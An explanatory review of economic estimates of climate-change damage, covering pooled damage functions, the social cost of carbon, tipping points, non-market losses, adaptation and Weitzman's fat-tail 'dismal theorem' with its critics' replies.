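The climate studies measure overlapping parts of the total loss, and none covers all of it. Tol took nine studies that break their totals down by sector and filled each gap with the average from the studies that covered that sector. This raised the loss by 72% on average. The same increase would raise his estimate of a 1.9% loss at 3°C to about 3.2%, close to the 3.1% in DICE-2023. Barrage and Nordhaus used a different method for the DICE-2023 figure, adding 1.5 percentage points to their survey result.

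Results also differ by method. Tol fitted a separate curve to the estimates from each method and used it to calculate the social cost of carbon, which was $87 per ton of carbon for expert surveys and $1 for the statistical studies in his main sample. In the largest recent survey on his list, experts put the loss at 8.5% for 3°C of warming, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. Tol finds it unclear why experts depart so far from the published literature. They may have good reason, if they are allowing for harms that nobody has costed, or they may be repeating the most alarming results they have heard. Pooling surveys with other studies doesn't show which explanation is right.

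Both pooled ranges are wide. At 3°C of warming, Tol's standard deviation is about 3.2 percentage points on the optimistic side and 4.4 on the pessimistic side. A range of two standard deviations in each direction runs from a 4% gain to an 11% loss. The range is skewed toward larger losses because most of the studies that report their uncertainty are skewed that way.

Tol also estimates how losses differ between countries. At 2.5°C of warming, a country 10°C hotter than another loses 3.7 percentage points more, and a country with half the income of another loses about 1.3 points more. Most countries lose more than the world average.

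### Pooling the social cost of carbon

Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, pooled estimates of the social cost of carbon, the models' final output, instead of estimates of damage. They collected 1,823 published values from 147 studies and surveyed the studies' authors. The published values for a ton emitted in 2020 average $132, excluding the most extreme.

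The experts thought this was too low because, in their view, too few studies include features such as lasting damage to growth, and many use unsuitable assumptions about damage and discount rates. Moore and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict a study's value from its assumptions, then used it to recalculate the values in the literature with assumptions that matched the experts' opinions. The average rose to $283, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $32 to $874.

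More than half of the $283 therefore reflects what the experts believe is wrong with the literature. They know the models well, but they also wrote the studies, and those who built lasting damage into a model probably think it belongs there. The estimate is best read as a summary of current professional opinion. It can't be converted into a percentage loss at 3°C, because it also depends on the discount rate.

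### Why the IPCC gives no single range

The IPCC's 2014 assessment put the loss from about 2°C of further warming at 0.2–2.0% of income, but called the estimates incomplete. The 2022 impacts volume of its Sixth Assessment reviewed newer studies in a box but gave no range, because the estimates differed so widely and their methods were so hard to compare that the IPCC could not identify a robust range with any confidence. It noted that some estimates were higher than those of 2014 and concluded, with low confidence, that losses could be larger than it had thought.

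The next assessment is in preparation. In May 2026, Emmerling and colleagues reviewed the attempts to pool estimates, including those by Tol and by Howard and Sterner, and found there was still considerable uncertainty about which damage function to use.

The IPCC's caution is a sound judgment of the evidence, but it leaves users to decide which estimates to use. Howard and McGartland argue that banks should draw on the whole pool instead of a single study, and Tol wants governments to use his curve, "warts and all". Rennels and colleagues keep their 100 models separate because they argue that averaging discards information about the worst cases. Their recommended policy keeps peak warming between 1.8°C and 2.6°C, depending on which model is right. Across all the policies they tested, the peak ranges from 1.8°C to 5°C.

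### The main estimates side by side

The table below gives income losses relative to a baseline without warming, using the estimates closest to 3°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures in 2100. The last column shows the income per person that would remain after these losses if it otherwise grew by 2% a year from 2024, reaching 4.5 times its 2024 level by 2100.

| Estimate | Method | Warming | Loss | Uncertainty or alternatives | Income in 2100 (2024 = 1) |
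|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tol | Pooled studies | 3°C | 1.9% | Gain of 4% to loss of 11% | 4.4 |
| Barrage and Nordhaus (DICE-2023) | Pooled studies plus additions | 3°C | 3.1% | 9% with the steeper function | 4.4 |
| Nath and colleagues | Regression, lasting but not permanent growth effect | About 3°C | 3.6–5.9% | Can't exclude permanent growth effects | 4.2–4.3 |
| OECD | Sector damages in a trade model | 2.7°C | 6.3% | "Large" | 4.2 |
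| Howard and Sterner | Pooled studies with switches | 3°C | 7.1–12.6% | 3.2–18.5%, depending on which effects count | 3.9–4.2 |
| Burke and colleagues | Regression, permanent growth effect | About 3°C | About 12% | 29% chance of a gain in the main version | 4.0 |
| Bilal and Känzig | Global temperature | 3.4°C | 53% | 29–77% | 2.1 |
| Neal and colleagues | Regressions with world weather added | Nearly 5°C | 19–86% | Range across three models | 0.6–3.6 |
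| Kotz and colleagues (**retracted December 2025**) | Regional regression | Nearly 5°C | 62% | 23% without the faulty data | 1.7 |

The last two rows aren't directly comparable with the others because both assume very high emissions, and Neal and colleagues measure losses against a low-emission future instead of a world without warming. The Burke figure is the published 23% loss scaled down to about 3°C, but the stated chance of a gain applies to the published figure. The Bilal and Känzig estimate would be about 45% at exactly 3°C, which would leave income at about 2.5 times its 2024 level.

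The remaining rows also measure different things. DICE, Tol and some studies in Howard and Sterner's pool include deaths and other harms outside the market, while the OECD, Nath and Burke figures cover only GDP. Two further estimates near 3°C would fall in the upper half of the table but use different measures. Mohaddes and Raissi's 2.5% loss under moderate emissions may be relative to the past warming trend, and Astier and colleagues' 6% is a loss of gross output.

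The pooled estimates measure warming from pre-industrial times, so they include losses that have already happened. Howard and Sterner's weighted formulas give a loss of 2.8–4.5% at today's 1.4°C, which would leave a further loss of about 4–8% between now and 2100, compared with 7.1–12.6% in the table. Bilal and Känzig count only the damage from warming after 2024, so the gap between their estimate and the pooled ones is wider than the table shows.

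## Tipping points and harms the estimates leave out

The pooled estimates differ most on catastrophic damage, which takes 9.2% of income at 3°C in Howard and Sterner's equation and 1% in DICE-2023. Most estimates also omit or barely cover other harms, and several of these omissions make the published losses too low. Many studies leave out adaptation, which raises their estimated losses.

### Eight tipping points in one model

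The 1% comes from *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021). A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, changes in a way that is hard to reverse. The paper also counts some gradual processes, such as permafrost thaw.

Dietz and colleagues found 52 papers with at least one tipping point in an economic model. Many of these treated it crudely, for example by cutting world GDP by an arbitrary amount, and only 21 modelled the physics of the tipping points. Dietz and colleagues rebuilt the equations of ten studies inside a single model, so that the tipping points could affect one another, and ran it 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Each country's losses from heat follow the Burke curve, with an effect halfway between a level effect and a permanent growth effect.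 The model counts damage from rising seas separately.

| Tipping point | How it reaches the economy | Change in the social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Methane escaping from frozen deposits under the sea | More methane in the air, so more warming | +13.1% |
| Thawing permafrost | More carbon dioxide and methane, so more warming | +8.4% |
| Breakup of the West Antarctic ice sheet | Higher seas | +2.9% |
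| Breakup of the Greenland ice sheet | Higher seas | +1.8% |
| A more variable Indian summer monsoon | Droughts and floods that change India's GDP directly | +1.3% |
| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | More carbon dioxide, so more warming | +0.1% |
| Slowdown of the Atlantic currents that carry heat north | Less warming in some countries, especially in Europe | −1.4% |
| Loss of Arctic sea ice and snow | More warming at first, less later | −1.7% |
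| All eight | | +24.5% |

Changes in ocean currents and melting ice lower the total estimated loss. The currents lower it because the model counts only their effect on temperature, and a cooler Europe loses less. The ice lowers it because standard climate models already include a constant amount of extra warming from melting, while the true amount falls as less ice is left to melt.

Together the eight tipping points raise the average social cost of carbon from $52 to $65 a ton, or 25%. The increase is smaller than that in three-quarters of the runs, because a few runs with very large increases pull up the average. The median increase is 19%, and the increase exceeds 132% in one run in 200. Dietz and colleagues then also varied the emission scenarios and the economic assumptions. The average increase rose to 43%, with a 95% range from roughly zero to 186%, and the social cost of carbon at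 least doubled in about a tenth of the runs. If warming affects only the economic growth rate, tipping points add 87% to a social cost that is already thousands of dollars a ton.

Seabed methane is the largest and least certain entry. It raises the social cost of carbon by 4% to 49%, depending on how much methane the modelers assume will escape.

Dietz and colleagues estimate that the eight tipping points cost about 1% of consumption at 3°C of warming and 1.4% at 6°C, though in some runs they cost more than 4%. In their model, most of the tipping points cause damage only by adding to warming or sea-level rise. A world that would have warmed by 2°C warms by 2.3°C, and the sea rises 61% more. In DICE, that extra 0.3°C would cost about 0.45% of output. In DICE-2023, Barrage and Nordhaus put the 1% loss at 3°C into a quadratic curve, so it grows to 4% at 6°C, almost three times the 1.4% that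 Dietz and colleagues found.

Dietz and colleagues call their result a probable underestimate. They leave out several known tipping points, such as the dieback of northern forests, and 12 of the 56 possible links between the eight they include. They also leave out much of the harm from those eight. They count the death of the Amazon only as 50 billion tons of carbon, about five years of current emissions, and include no cost for lost species or rainfall. The climate scientist Tim Lenton told Inside Climate News, in *New Research Explores the Costs of Climate Tipping Points*, that the true cost could be much greater, partly because most economic research neglects the disproportionate harm from extreme weather.

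### The dispute over the 1.4%

Lenton later joined Steve Keen and four others in a letter to the journal, *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2022). They find it "inconceivable" that destroying critical parts of today's climate would reduce consumption by just 1.4% at 6°C of warming. The Earth was last that warm about 40 million years ago. They also reject the finding that weaker Atlantic currents would help the economy, citing research that predicts a "catastrophic" fall in food production.

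Much of the letter concerns a formula for harms outside the market, which Dietz and colleagues had borrowed from an older model, MERGE. The formula sets these harms at 2% of income for 2.5°C of warming and increases them with the square of the warming, so they would equal all income at 17.7°C. MERGE's designers took the 2% from what the United States spent on environmental protection in the mid-1990s, when the world had warmed by only 0.5°C. Keen and colleagues therefore apply the 2% to 0.5°C of warming, which makes the harms equal all income at about 3.5°C.

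In *Reply to Keen et al.*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) answer that the 1.4% is only the extra damage from tipping points, on top of the much larger damage from 6°C of warming. Their main results don't use the MERGE formula, and adding it raises the effect of tipping points on the social cost of carbon only from 24.5% to 26.9%. They also point out that the new calibration counts all American environmental spending as climate spending.

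The reply is right on these points. The recalibrated curve would put harms outside the market at 16% of income at today's 1.4°C of warming, and the S-shaped curve that Keen and colleagues prefer gives 19% today and 92% at 3°C. But their objection to the 1.4% doesn't depend on either curve, because a figure that counts the death of the Amazon as five years of emissions can't be a full account of what the change would cost. The 1.4% is better read as a lower bound, as Dietz and colleagues describe it, but DICE-2023 uses the matching 1% as a central estimate.

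### Goods that money can't replace

A second omission is the rising value of nature as people get richer. If the economy grows and nature doesn't, each remaining forest or clean river becomes scarcer relative to other goods, so people will give up more of those goods to keep it. How much more depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one good makes up for the loss of another. It ranges from zero, where no amount of one good replaces the other, to infinity, where the two are perfect substitutes.

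Economists often write well-being as

Well-being = [α × nature^θ + (1 − α) × goods^θ]^(1/θ)

where α is the weight on nature and the elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − θ). Suppose α is 0.1 and people today have one unit each of nature and of market goods. With an elasticity of 0.5, θ is −1 and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (0.1/nature + 0.9/goods). By 2100 people have 4.5 units of goods. If nature is intact, their well-being is 3.33. If warming destroys a fifth of it, well-being falls to 3.08, the same as with intact nature and only 4.0 units of goods. Losing a fifth of nature is then as bad as losing 11% of all goods.

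| Elasticity of substitution | Cut in goods as bad as losing a fifth of nature, today | The same, in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 11.1% |

The three assumptions hardly differ today, but by 2100 they differ by a factor of more than 20. Food works in a similar way when losses are large. If food makes up 4% of consumption and half the harvest fails, the loss is equivalent to losing about 2% of other goods if they are perfect substitutes for food. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, it is about 8%, not counting the famine. Models of farm trade capture part of this effect because their food prices rise as harvests fall, but DICE can't because it has only one good.

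Sterner and Persson (2008) brought this argument into climate policy in *An Even Sterner Review*. They wrote that DICE, FUND and PAGE all implicitly treated consumer goods and nature as perfect substitutes, so that a dollar of extra gadgets made up for a dollar of lost nature. Their version of DICE uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead. Its optimal emission cuts are deeper than those recommended in the British government's 2006 Stern Review, even though it uses Nordhaus's high discount rate rather than Stern's much lower one.

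DICE takes damage as a percentage of output, so the dollar value of lost nature already grows with the economy. This is roughly the middle row of the table, where the loss is 2.4% at both dates. *Relative Prices and Climate Policy* (Drupp and Hänsel, 2021) finds that allowing for scarcity explicitly can therefore make the best climate policy either stricter or looser, depending on whether the true elasticity is below or above the one implicit in DICE. In the paper's central case it is below, and the price of non-market goods relative to market goods rises by 4.1% a year in 2020 and by 1.9% a year in 2100. This raises the social cost of carbon by more than half and lowers the temperature at which the best policy stabilizes the climate by 0.6°C.

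Economists can be fairly confident of the correction's direction, but they can't observe how a whole society trades nature against goods, so they have to infer the elasticity indirectly, which leaves the correction's size uncertain. The size also depends on how much of the harm falls outside markets. The experts Nordhaus surveyed in 1994 put that share at a little over a third on average, and respondents to a 2015 survey put it at half.

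### Conflict, migration and political breakdown

Sector models include no damage from wars and coups. GDP regressions should capture some of this damage, since a civil war lowers output, but only for the kinds of conflict that have already happened.

The best evidence in the studies covered so far is Dell and colleagues' finding that in poor countries, a year 1°C hotter than usual raises the chance of an irregular change of leader from 4.5% to 8.9%. If that effect were permanent and grew in proportion to warming, 3°C would raise the chance to about 18% a year, or one coup or similar upheaval every five or six years instead of every 22. Few people would trust that extrapolation, for the same reasons it is risky to extend the growth results. A few violent episodes can also dominate such data, as Rwanda's genocide does in the Burke regression.

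The data contain no precedent for much larger upheavals. Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021), in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, write that at 4°C to 6°C many parts of the world would become uninhabitable. They expect this to force hundreds of millions of people, possibly billions, to move, probably causing severe and long conflicts. Climate models project heat waves on the densely populated North China Plain in which people could not safely work outdoors, but the forecasts of migration and conflict are Stern and colleagues' judgment, and they give no probability or cost for either.

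Migration can also reduce global losses, as it does in the OECD's model and in Cruz and Rossi-Hansberg's, because workers leave places where they have become less productive. The harm comes when people can't move or when their arrival leads to violence. Those models include neither conflict nor the collapse of governments. Including conflict would raise the estimated loss, but no study gives a credible figure for how much.

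### Adaptation and richer societies

Farmers can change crops, cities can build sea walls, and households can buy air conditioners. Estimates that ignore such responses are too high, especially those from regressions that treat a century of warming as a series of unexpected hot years.

Rising wealth might reduce the losses considerably. Tol found that losses were about 1.3 percentage points larger for each halving of a country's income. If the same relationship held over time, a world 4.5 times as rich as today's would lose about 2.8 points less at 2.5°C (1.3 × log₂ 4.5), which is more than Tol's average loss at 3°C. But rich countries differ from poor ones in more than income, and Burke and colleagues found that income made almost no difference once they accounted for temperature.

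The claim that richer societies will suffer less from climate change is strongest for crops and weakest for ecosystems. Economic growth shrinks farming's share of income, which is why crop losses in the GIVE model fall as a share of GDP. It leaves the cost of deaths unchanged as a share of income, because the monetary value placed on preventing a death rises in proportion to income. But growth makes the loss of nature count for more if nature has no good substitute.

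Different levels of confidence in adaptation also explain much of the disagreement among the experts Nordhaus interviewed in 1994. For 3°C of warming by 2090, economists outside environmental economics expected an average loss of 0.4% of world output, while natural scientists expected 12.3%. One respondent thought economies were so adaptable that the effect would be "essentially zero" in most scenarios, while another feared that society would respond about as well as it did in the Dark Ages.

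Adaptation also has limits and costs. Air conditioning can cool a factory but not a wheat field, and sea walls use money that people could have spent on other things. GDP doesn't reflect this cost, because building a wall counts as output.

### Keen's wider critique

In a 2020 article, Keen goes beyond the dispute over tipping points. He argues that economists' damage estimates are low because of the assumptions behind them, and that the true damage may be at least ten times as large and could threaten the survival of civilization.

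One of Keen's objections is that economists treated indoor work as safe from climate change, as Nordhaus did in 1991. The IPCC's 2014 assessment still stated that manufacturing and services mostly take place in controlled environments and "are not really exposed to climate change". Dell and colleagues found that industrial output in poor countries grew more slowly in hot years, which supports Keen. But economists produced that evidence, and regressions on total output count every industry, indoors or out. The objection therefore applies to the older sector studies, and to pooled estimates to the extent that they still rely on those studies.

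Keen also criticizes inferring the effects of warming from income differences between warmer and colder places. Florida averages 22.5°C and North Dakota 4.7°C, yet both are rich by world standards. Keen fitted a curve to the American states and found that income per person falls by 0.318% times the square of the difference in degrees between a state's temperature and the national average. Applied to 3°C of global warming, this gives a loss of 2.9%, close to the 3.1% in DICE-2023. The figure means little, because temperature differences between states don't reflect the effects of melting ice sheets or a shifting monsoon. An early study by Robert Mendelsohn and colleagues used such comparisons to project that 2.5°C of warming would benefit the world economy by $145 billion a year.

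Tol defended part of this reasoning on Twitter in 2019, arguing that climate can't be a main cause of income because Alaska and Maryland are about equally rich although their temperatures differ by more than 10°C. The climate scientist Daniel Swain replied that a world 10°C warmer isn't today's climate with 10 degrees added everywhere. Asked whether people could manage such a world, Tol answered: "We'd move indoors, much like the Saudis have." Tol is right that the comparison refutes the crude claim that climate determines income, but it can't show that 10°C of global warming would be manageable, since Saudi Arabia buys its food from cooler countries. Most newer studies avoid the problem by comparing each country with itself over time, though they have other weaknesses.

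The third complaint is that the models use smooth damage curves. Nordhaus defended the quadratic by citing a 2008 survey of tipping points by Lenton and colleagues. In his summary, the survey found no critical tipping point that would take effect within 300 years until warming reached at least 3°C. But the survey lists the loss of Arctic summer sea ice, which could begin between 0.5°C and 2°C of warming and take about ten years. Nordhaus had rated that loss of low concern, in a column that does not appear in the survey. Lenton's team ranked it among the greatest threats and warned that smooth projections could lull society into "a false sense of security". Lenton confirmed to Keen that the survey does not support using a smooth function.

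Nordhaus clearly misdescribed the survey, but a smooth curve can still be a reasonable average of abrupt events. Suppose that crossing a threshold costs 10% of output, and that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1°C and 5°C. The expected loss then rises steadily across that range, by 2.5 percentage points per degree. The smooth curve does not show that the actual loss will be either nothing or 10%, which matters a great deal to anyone who dislikes risk. Keen also fairly criticizes how Nordhaus and Moffat searched for studies in 2017. They took their candidates mainly from a database of economics journals, and one number on their final list appears to be the output of Nordhaus's own model.

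Keen's criticism shows that the old estimates had poor foundations, but it doesn't supply a better number, and Keen's argument for much larger damage is weaker. It rests on the near-perfect correlation between world energy use and world GDP, which have grown together. From this Keen infers that if people had stopped adding carbon dioxide to the air in 2020, when fossil fuels supplied 85% of energy, GDP would have fallen by about 85%. That would be the cost of giving up fossil fuels overnight, not the harm from warming.

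### Whether such models should set policy

Better damage functions would answer much of this criticism, but Stern and colleagues argue, for two reasons, that the models would still not be a good basis for choosing a climate target.

The first objection is that the models' answers change too much with the assumptions. Nordhaus's 2018 work put the optimal warming for 2100 above 3°C. Two years later, Martin Hänsel and colleagues updated the damage function, climate science and discounting in DICE, and the optimal path became consistent with the Paris Agreement. Stern and colleagues argue that a model that can give either answer, depending on disputed choices, has "very limited value" as a guide to policy, though its supporters could read the change as progress.

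A model that weighs every outcome by its probability needs to know those probabilities, and nobody knows them for a climate that no human society has experienced. Nobody can list all the possible outcomes either. Stern and colleagues therefore defend what they call the guardrail approach, which governments followed in the Paris Agreement. They first rule out any path with an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, then look for the cheapest of the rest, just as the law sets an alcohol limit for drivers without calculating the best amount to drink. More than 190 countries were able to agree on a temperature limit this way without agreeing on damages or discount rates. An economist can build the limit into DICE as a constraint. In DICE-2023, holding warming below 2°C costs only about 0.2% of the total value of consumption compared with the model's preferred path.

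The guardrail approach still needs damage estimates to some extent. Judging whether a risk is unacceptable, and whether the cost of avoiding it is moderate, involves the same quantities that the models are used to estimate. Choosing between limits of 1.5°C and 2°C, for example, depends on how much worse 2°C would be. Stern and colleagues concede that a model with the limit built in can't help choose that limit.

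Rennels and colleagues use 100 models without assigning them probabilities. They chose the policy that minimizes the largest regret in any model, where regret is the loss from not following the best policy for that model. This rule gives extreme models great influence, and it led to a policy of ending net emissions by 2050. The policy with the smallest average regret across all the models also reached net zero by 2050, and differed mainly in removing less carbon dioxide from the air in later decades.

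## Extreme warming and fat-tailed risk

Planners who assign a probability to every outcome, instead of comparing regrets as Rennels and colleagues do, face a different problem. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that, under certain assumptions, a tiny chance of catastrophe outweighs everything else in a cost-benefit calculation, and the expected benefit of preventing it is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

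The theorem depends on how fast probabilities shrink as outcomes get worse. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, they shrink exponentially or faster. In a fat-tailed one they shrink more slowly, so that each doubling in the size of the outcome might, for example, divide its probability by eight. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted one distribution of each kind to the same evidence on climate sensitivity, so that both gave a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is 1.4% with the fat tail and less than one in a million with the thin one.

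### Why the expected loss is infinite

A dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often write the value of an extra unit of consumption as C^(−η), where C is consumption as a multiple of today's level and η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times more than it is today when consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times more when it falls to a hundredth. As consumption approaches zero, the value rises without limit.

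The theorem also requires a fat tail, which results from limited data. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of an outcome six units worse than average is then one in a billion. If there is a 10% chance that the standard deviation is 3 instead, that chance rises to about one in 440. Uncertainty about the spread therefore raises the probability of extreme outcomes far more than that of moderate ones. Weitzman averages over every possible spread, giving larger ones less weight, and gets a distribution with fat tails. More studies make the tails thinner, but they stay fat after any finite number of studies because extreme events are too rare for the data to rule out a large spread.

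The last step combines the two. Let x be the fall in the logarithm of consumption, so that consumption is e^(−x) times today's level and an extra unit is worth e^(ηx). The average value of an extra unit is then

Average value = ∫ e^(ηx) × p(x) dx

where p(x) is the probability density of a fall of x. For large x, a bell curve shrinks like e^(−x²/2), while the fat-tailed distribution shrinks like 1/x^m, where m grows with the amount of evidence. The table shows the two products for η = 2 and m = 20, leaving out constant factors.

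| x | Consumption left (today = 1) | Value of an extra unit | Value × thin tail | Value × fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁸ | 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 6 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10⁻³¹³ | 500 |

With the thin tail, the products shrink to zero and the integral is finite, but with the fat tail they eventually grow without limit, because an exponential outgrows any power, however large m is. The integral is then infinite, and in the model people would give up almost everything today for one more certain unit of consumption in the future. Raising the discount rate leaves the integral infinite, because it only multiplies it by a smaller positive number.

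In the table's example, the fat-tailed product starts rising only once consumption falls below 0.005% of today's level, long after everyone would have starved.

### A cap tied to the value of survival

Weitzman accepts that an infinite answer is no use for policy, so he sets a floor under consumption, D, below which people die. He ties it to V, the value people place on survival relative to their consumption. Someone with a V of 100 would give up 1% of consumption to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death. The floor is

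D = [1 + (η − 1)V]^(−1/(η − 1))

With η at 2, this is 1 ÷ (1 + V). Studies of the risks people accept for money suggest a V of roughly 100 for a single life. The survival of civilization is presumably worth much more per person, but nobody knows how much. Under the same assumptions, people would give up a share qV ÷ (1 + qV) of their consumption to remove a probability q of catastrophe. The table gives this share for a catastrophe with a 0.5% chance. Weitzman reports the middle row, and the others follow from the formula.

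| Value of survival (V) | Lowest possible consumption | Share of consumption people would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% of today's | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

The cap makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on a number that no market or survey can supply.

### How well scientists know climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the main example in the 2009 paper. Weitzman averaged the upper limits of 22 studies cited in the IPCC's 2007 report, and put the chance of a sensitivity above 7°C at about 5% and above 10°C at about 1%. High values are hard to rule out because of the way feedbacks work. A doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by only about 1.2°C by itself, but that warming causes other changes, such as more water vapor in the air, that warm it further. If g is the strength of these feedbacks,

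Climate sensitivity = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − g)

A g of 0.6 gives a sensitivity of 3°C. If the true value of g is 0.4, the sensitivity is 2°C, and if it is 0.8, the sensitivity is 6°C. Underestimating g therefore causes a much larger error in sensitivity than overestimating it by the same amount.

Weitzman then added 0.067 to g to account for the carbon that warming would release from soils and permafrost. The 0.067 is an estimate from Antarctic ice cores. The addition raises a sensitivity of 7°C to 11.5°C, and one of 10°C to 22.6°C. He rounded the results to a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures "wildly uncertain".

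Nordhaus disputed them in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), an early version of the reply he published a year later. He argued that averaging the upper limits of independent studies exaggerates the uncertainty, because the studies together contain more information than any one of them. In his example, one estimate rests on 10 observations and another on 10,000, and the average of their upper limits lies about 18 times as far from the center as the limit from all the observations together. The exaggeration is smaller for climate studies because they overlap in their data and methods, but the objection is sound. Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of ice-core data to set a ceiling on climate sensitivity. Temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together over that time, by nearly 11°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. That figure must overstate the effect of carbon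 dioxide, because warming also releases the gas. He would therefore rule out a sensitivity above about 12°C.

The evidence has since narrowed the likely range. Cai reports that the IPCC put it at 2°C to 4.5°C in 2007 and 2.5°C to 4.0°C in 2021, with a best estimate of 3°C both times. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%. If the remaining third is split evenly above and below the range, there is a 17% chance of more than 4°C. The table shows how much the narrower range reduces the chance of extreme values, using the two kinds of distribution that Weitzman fitted in 2011.

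| Evidence used to fit the curve | Above 6°C, fat tail | Above 6°C, thin tail | Above 10°C, fat tail | Above 10°C, thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% chance above 4.5°C (Weitzman, 2011) | 6% | 2% | 1.4% | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 17% chance above 4.0°C (IPCC, 2021) | 4% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1 in 80 billion |

Better evidence has lowered all four probabilities, but it has not shown which kind of tail is right. At 6°C, the fat tail's probability is now nearly 20 times the thin tail's, up from three times before. These figures are for the eventual warming from one doubling of CO2, and at the high end that warming would take centuries to arrive in full.

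### The critics' replies

The theorem requires the value of an extra unit of consumption to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that a society with these preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect, even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. No real society behaves this way, and people accept small risks of death every day.

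The tail must also be fat enough. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its earlier level is proportional to a power of c, such as c³. The average value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only if risk aversion is at least as large as the exponent. To estimate the exponent, he collected falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods and by more than half in about 1%. The estimated exponent was 4.2 for all falls of at least 15%, and 2.4, give or take 0.75, for falls of more than 70%.

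Nordhaus's data don't rule the theorem out. He concludes from a typical power of 3 that the theorem would need a risk aversion of at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show. But his estimates describe the cumulative distribution, for which the threshold is 3, and the estimate for the worst disasters would put it at about 2.4. Economists commonly use values between 1.5 and 4. The data are also weak evidence about a global disaster, because the most extreme cases all come from Liberia, which could still trade with countries that were not collapsing.

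Nordhaus also points out that the theorem leaves out the effect of policy. If no spending could stop the largest asteroids, an infinite expected loss from them would be no reason to spend anything. This objection is weaker for climate change, because policy affects the chance of extreme warming. In Weitzman's fat-tailed case, the chance of eventually passing 10°C is 3.2% if greenhouse gases settle at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and 0.8% if they settle at 500.

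In another reply, *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) accepts fat tails and examines whether they matter once the value of an extra unit of consumption has a limit. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. In his model, consumption is 1 ÷ (1 + T) of its level without warming, where T is the warming, and risk aversion is 2. He then assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising above some temperature. The table gives the average of this value, calculated from his equations, relative to a world without warming.

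| Temperature at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 50°C | 13.0 | 39.3 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

If the limit applies below about 10°C, the thin tail justifies more spending on emission cuts than the fat tail does. Moderate warming then matters more than the extremes, and the thin tail gives a 22% chance of warming above 3°C, against 16% for the fat tail. Pindyck infers that strict climate policy doesn't need a fat tail, only a significant chance of a catastrophe that policy could prevent. That conclusion seems right, but how much more spending the thin tail justifies depends on his damage curve, which removes half of consumption at 1°C and three-quarters at 3°C. With a curve closer to published estimates, moderate warming would do little harm and the extremes would matter more.

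Climate change also competes with other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism, for the money people would spend on prevention. Pindyck notes that if people would pay 10% of GDP to avoid any one of 12 catastrophes, they can't pay 120% to avoid them all, so the amount they would pay to avoid each must fall.

The remaining criticism concerns the formula for well-being. Millner (2013), in *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks*, sorts the objections into three kinds: the theorem may not matter for cost-benefit analysis, the tails may not be fat, and the utility function may behave badly near zero. He proposes a welfare measure from population ethics that gives catastrophes less weight. There is a good case for changing the measure, because when η is above 1, Weitzman's original formula makes a life at almost zero consumption infinitely worse than no life at all. Hardly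 anyone would defend that on ethical grounds, and economists chose the formula largely because it is easy to work with.

### Weitzman's answer

Weitzman calls the infinity "a side show". Critics can remove it by limiting the value of consumption, cutting off the distribution or assuming a thin tail, but the finite answer then depends heavily on which of these they choose. Pindyck's model supports him. With a fat tail, the average value in the table rises from 7.9 to 39.3 as the temperature limit moves from 5°C to 50°C, and the climate data don't show where the limit belongs.

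Weitzman offers a rough calculation. Americans implicitly value a life at about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. At a greenhouse gas level equivalent to 800 parts per million, his fat-tailed distribution gives about a one-in-20 chance of eventually passing 10°C. If such warming killed all of humanity, each person would pay ten years' income to avoid the risk. The long delay before such warming would lower this figure, and the loss of all future generations would raise it, perhaps by a lot. Weitzman says the calculation "has many serious flaws", and uses it to show how hard it is to place any upper bound on the figure.

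He also argues that uncertainty about the tail is a reason for caution. A policymaker who thinks a fat tail and a thin tail are equally likely should lean toward the policy that suits a fat tail, because wrongly assuming a fat tail does less harm than wrongly assuming a thin one. Waiting to learn which is right is hard to justify because the damage would be slow to undo. If carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the concentration would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years.

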